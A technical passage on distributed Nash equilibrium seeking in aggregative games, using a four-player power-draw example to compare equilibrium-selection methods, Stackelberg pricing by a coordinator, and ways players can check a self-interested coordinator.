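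| Cummings and colleagues | All other players, but not the mediator | A player's report | Approximate equilibrium, many players needed |

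## What can a coordinator do beyond adding up actions?

Besides adding up reports and adjusting a price, the coordinator can help determine which equilibrium the players reach when a game has several.

Suppose the four players divide their power between an early and a late slot. Player i draws p_i early and q_i late, and its cost depends on the sum p_i + q_i as it used to depend on x_i. At equilibrium the sums must be (0, 1, 3, 4), but each player can split its sum between the slots in any way, because power costs the same in both.

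The division does matter to the grid. A line loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of its load, so we can use P² + Q² as the social cost, where P and Q are the total early and late loads. If everyone draws early, the social cost is 8² = 64. If they split the load evenly, it is 4² + 4² = 32. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each player's own cost is the same in both.

An ordinary gradient method does not account for this difference. Each player's two slopes are equal, so every step changes p_i and q_i by the same amount and P − Q never changes. Players who start at zero happen to reach the best equilibrium, but if they start by drawing everything early, they stay there. The guarantees do not account for the difference either. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025), for instance, proves that every limit point of its averaged actions is a Nash equilibrium,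 but not which one.

Samadi and Yousefian (2023), in *Improved guarantees for optimal Nash equilibrium seeking and bilevel variational inequalities*, give a two-player example in which player 2 always chooses 10 at equilibrium and player 1 may choose anything from 11 to 60. The social cost, defined as half the sum of the squared choices, ranges from 110.5 to 1,850 across these equilibria. They want to find both ends of such a range because the price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome, and the price of stability compares the best equilibrium with that same outcome. The worst equilibrium is harder to find because maximising a convex cost is a nonconvex problem, for which their method guarantees only a stationary point.

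### A nudge that fades

Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2022), in *Optimal selection and tracking of generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, let the players take an ordinary equilibrium-seeking step and then a small step downhill on the system's objective φ. If y is the result of the first step, the second gives

y − β_k∇φ(y),

where the weight β_k shrinks to zero. The coordinator collects y and sends each player its part of the gradient ∇φ.

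In the two-slot game, the second step subtracts 2β_kP from every p_i and 2β_kQ from every q_i, which multiplies the imbalance P − Q by 1 − 8β_k. A constant weight would remove the imbalance but also distort the game. With β = 0.01 and an ordinary step of ⅛ in each slot, the players would settle at a total of 7.56 instead of 8.

The weight can also fade too fast. If it starts at 0.05 and halves every round, players who begin with everything early stop with an imbalance of about 3.1. The weights must therefore add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. Both 0.05/k and 0.05/k^0.6 qualify, but they behave differently after 100 rounds:

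| Weight in round k | Imbalance between slots | Shortfall in total draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05/k | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 0.05/k^0.6 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

A slower fade improves the choice of equilibrium sooner but keeps the players away from equilibrium for longer.

With a shared limit, the method searches only among variational equilibria. In the single-slot game with a line capacity of 4, it therefore cannot select the even split (1, 1, 1, 1), even if that split would be best for the system.

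Nudging also relies on players following the nudges. A selfish player has no reason to leave the final equilibrium, but might ignore the nudges before reaching it. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) have a mediator pay the players instead. The method assumes only that each player learns well enough for its average regret to vanish. The mediator pays players a little for taking the target action and compensates them when others deviate. In games with finitely many actions, the average payment can fall like T^(−1/4) over T rounds. The total still grows, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every time horizon.

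### The Tikhonov-based method

Tikhonov regularisation adds a small, well-behaved term to a problem with many solutions so that one of them stands out. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2023), in *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-Based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection*, apply it to games with shared limits. In outer iteration k, the players' slopes become

F(x) + γ_k∇φ(x) + α(x − x^k),

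where x^k is the point at which the iteration began. The α term discourages large moves and makes the modified game strongly monotone. Price copies and the variables that bring them into agreement get the same treatment. The players then solve the modified game in an inner loop:

1. Each player exchanges actions and price copies with its neighbours and receives its part of ∇φ from the coordinator.
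2. It takes a preconditioned forward-backward step, with the reflected violation as before.
3. The coordinator computes the new gradient and measures how far the variables moved.
4. Once the movement is small enough, the coordinator ends the inner loop, and the next outer iteration starts from there with a smaller γ.

The theorem requires F to be monotone and Lipschitz, and each player's action set to be closed, bounded and convex. The shared limits must be linear, and some permitted actions must satisfy them strictly. The objective φ must be convex and smooth, and must grow without bound in every direction. Line loss alone fails the last condition, because it stays the same when two players make equal and opposite shifts between slots. Adding a small penalty on every variable fixes this.

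The accuracy condition is harder to meet because, from some outer iteration onward, the players must solve each modified game exactly, which takes infinitely many inner steps. Benenati and colleagues point to a weaker condition, which requires only that the error shrink faster than γ_k. Earlier theory allows this when all variables are bounded. But prices have no built-in bound, though they usually stay bounded in practice.

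In tests on 100 random games with ten players, the Tikhonov method converged about as fast as the 2022 method. Its inner loop needs extra rounds, but the loop's linear convergence offsets them. The Tikhonov method needed more careful tuning, and a slower fade again gave a better objective value but a larger equilibrium error. The plots extend to about a million iterations, so choosing an equilibrium takes far more iterations than finding one.

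Each player must also hear from everyone who affects its cost. In an aggregative game, this means hearing from every other player, unless the coordinator also broadcasts the average.

### Choosing an equilibrium without a coordinator

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed coordination for seeking the optimal Nash equilibrium of aggregative games*, replace the coordinator with a second tracked quantity. The social cost is a sum of terms g_i(x_i, x̄), one per player. Player i tracks the average action with v_i, as usual, and uses y_i to track how strongly the players' terms respond to the average. Its update is

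x_i^new = x_i − γ_k[F_i(x_i, v_i) + η_k(h_i + y_i)],

where h_i is the direct effect of player i's action on its own term g_i. Both γ_k and η_k shrink, with η_k shrinking more slowly.

Each message contains two numbers per time slot instead of one, so a plan for 24 slots takes 48. The assumptions are a bigger drawback. Players cannot have individual or shared limits, which excludes any car with a maximum charging rate. The social cost must be strongly convex, and the network needs fixed two-way links and a doubly stochastic W.

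| Method | Who supplies the system's gradient | Players' limits | System's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benenati and colleagues, 2022 | Coordinator, or each player if the objective is a sum of private terms | Own and shared | Convex |
| Benenati and colleagues, 2023 | Coordinator | Own and linear shared | Convex, unbounded in every direction |
| Ma and colleagues | Players, by tracking | None allowed | Strongly convex |

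Ma and colleagues tested their method on five cars and three time slots. The price rose with demand in one slot and was flat in the other two, so there were many equilibria. Their plots show the cars approaching the best equilibrium.

In the two-slot game, the imbalance on a ring would shrink exactly as fast as with a coordinator using the same weights, because tracking preserves the totals. With the step sizes from the cars' test, the weights fade so quickly that an initial imbalance of 8 would still be about 0.7 after a million rounds. The theorem allows weights that fade much more slowly, but the distortion would then last longer.

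### Setting prices in anticipation

When a game's only equilibrium is a poor one, the coordinator can't improve the outcome by selecting an equilibrium. In the original four-player game, the players' costs add up to −39 at equilibrium, but the minimum possible total is −52. To get closer to that minimum, the coordinator has to change the game.

Suppose the coordinator adds a surcharge of λ per unit. Every player then draws λ/6 less, and the total falls to 8 − ⅔λ. The players' combined cost, excluding the surcharge, is lowest at λ = 4, where it is −47.

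This makes the coordinator the leader in a Stackelberg game. It commits to a price first, and the players, called followers, settle at the equilibrium for that price. Unlike a coordinator that only reacts to demand when it updates the price, a leader anticipates how demand will respond. Suppose the leader is a retailer that wants to maximise its revenue from a surcharge λ, which is λ(8 − ⅔λ). The best surcharge is 6, which earns 24. A retailer that treated demand as fixed would keep raising the surcharge until it reached 12 and total demand fell to zero.

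The leader doesn't need the players' cost functions to predict their response. In the method of Grontas, Belgioioso and colleagues (2023), in *BIG Hype*, each follower updates its action and also its sensitivity, the rate at which that action changes with the price. For the four players, with a step of ¼, the sensitivity update is

s_i^new = s_i − ¼(2s_i + S + 1),

where S is the sum of the sensitivities. Starting from zero, the values run −0.25, −0.125, −0.1875 and approach −1/6. The leader collects and broadcasts only S, so the work per follower doesn't grow with the fleet.

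When the followers' actions are limited, the leader may find only a local solution. For example, suppose three players value power at 12, the fourth values it at 20, and none of them can sell it.

| Surcharge | Total draw | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.67 | 32.7 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 33.3 |

Revenue peaks at a surcharge of 7, dips at 8 and peaks again at 10. At 8 the three smaller players stop drawing, and the remaining demand reacts less to price. A retailer that raises the surcharge in small steps stops at 7, because any small change from there lowers revenue.

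Fabiani, Tajeddini and colleagues (2020) explain in *Local Stackelberg equilibrium seeking in generalized aggregative games* why the leader's problem is hard in general. Each limit either binds or has a price of zero, and these either-or conditions make the leader's set of possible outcomes nonconvex and sometimes split it into separate pieces. They relax each condition by letting the product of the price and the unused capacity be as large as a small number θ. They then repeatedly solve a convex approximation around the current point, so they cannot rule out a better solution further away.

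Their followers have convex quadratic costs and linear limits. If the followers have several equilibria, the leader assumes they will choose the one it likes best. In a simulated charging game, where a retailer sets prices for a fleet over 24 hours, each approximation took 50 to 75 inner iterations on average. (The cars' cost function, as printed, subtracts the payment for power instead of adding it, which is probably a misprint.)

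Grontas and colleagues avoid the optimistic assumption by requiring a strongly monotone follower game, which has one equilibrium for each price. The leader's problem is still nonconvex in general. *On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games* (2023) likewise guarantees a local equilibrium, and *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) aims for an approximately stationary point.

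### A coordinator with its own aims

A coordinator can leave the players worse off without being hacked, just by doing what its owner wants. If the retailer charges 6 and keeps the revenue, the players' combined cost rises from −39 to −21. In the simulation by Fabiani and colleagues, a larger θ also raised the retailer's revenue and moved the cars further from equilibrium, so a retailer that runs the algorithm has a reason to choose a larger θ.

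Publishing the rules isn't enough to keep the retailer honest, because it can still misstate the line's capacity. A surcharge of 6 is the correct price for a line that can carry 4 units. The retailer could claim that capacity, follow the published price update exactly and collect its 24. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't expose the false claim, so somebody independent has to measure the line.

The rules can also remove the coordinator's profit motive by requiring it to return the revenue to the players. If each player receives a fixed refund of 6, their combined cost falls to −45, which is lower than without a surcharge. Players 3 and 4 are still worse off than without it, with costs of −12 and −19.5 instead of −13.5 and −24, so the coordinator still has to decide who pays.

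Restricting the coordinator to one public price further protects the players. With separate surcharges of 4, 5, 7 and 8, the retailer would earn 29 and leave the players with a combined cost of −9.75. The restriction also limits a well-meaning coordinator, which could reach a combined cost of −52 with separate surcharges but only −47 with a single price.

Cummings and colleagues' mediator is weaker still, because it can only give advice. But it can choose an approximate equilibrium that nearly optimises any linear function of the players' actions. The guarantee does not cover line loss, because line loss is quadratic.

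Players can check a selection rule most easily when the objective depends only on totals. In the two-slot game, the coordinator could broadcast P and Q and let the players calculate the nudges 2β_kP and 2β_kQ themselves. The coordinator would then only add up actions, and the players could verify its sums as before. If the objective depends on individual actions, as the load on each branch of the grid does, checking the gradient requires data that players may want to keep private.

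Each player can also test the final outcome by computing its own slope from the true average. If the coordinator had secretly kept the weight at 0.01, every slope would be about −0.66 instead of zero. But the slopes are zero at every equilibrium of the two-slot game, including the one with everything early, so the players also need to check the value of the objective.
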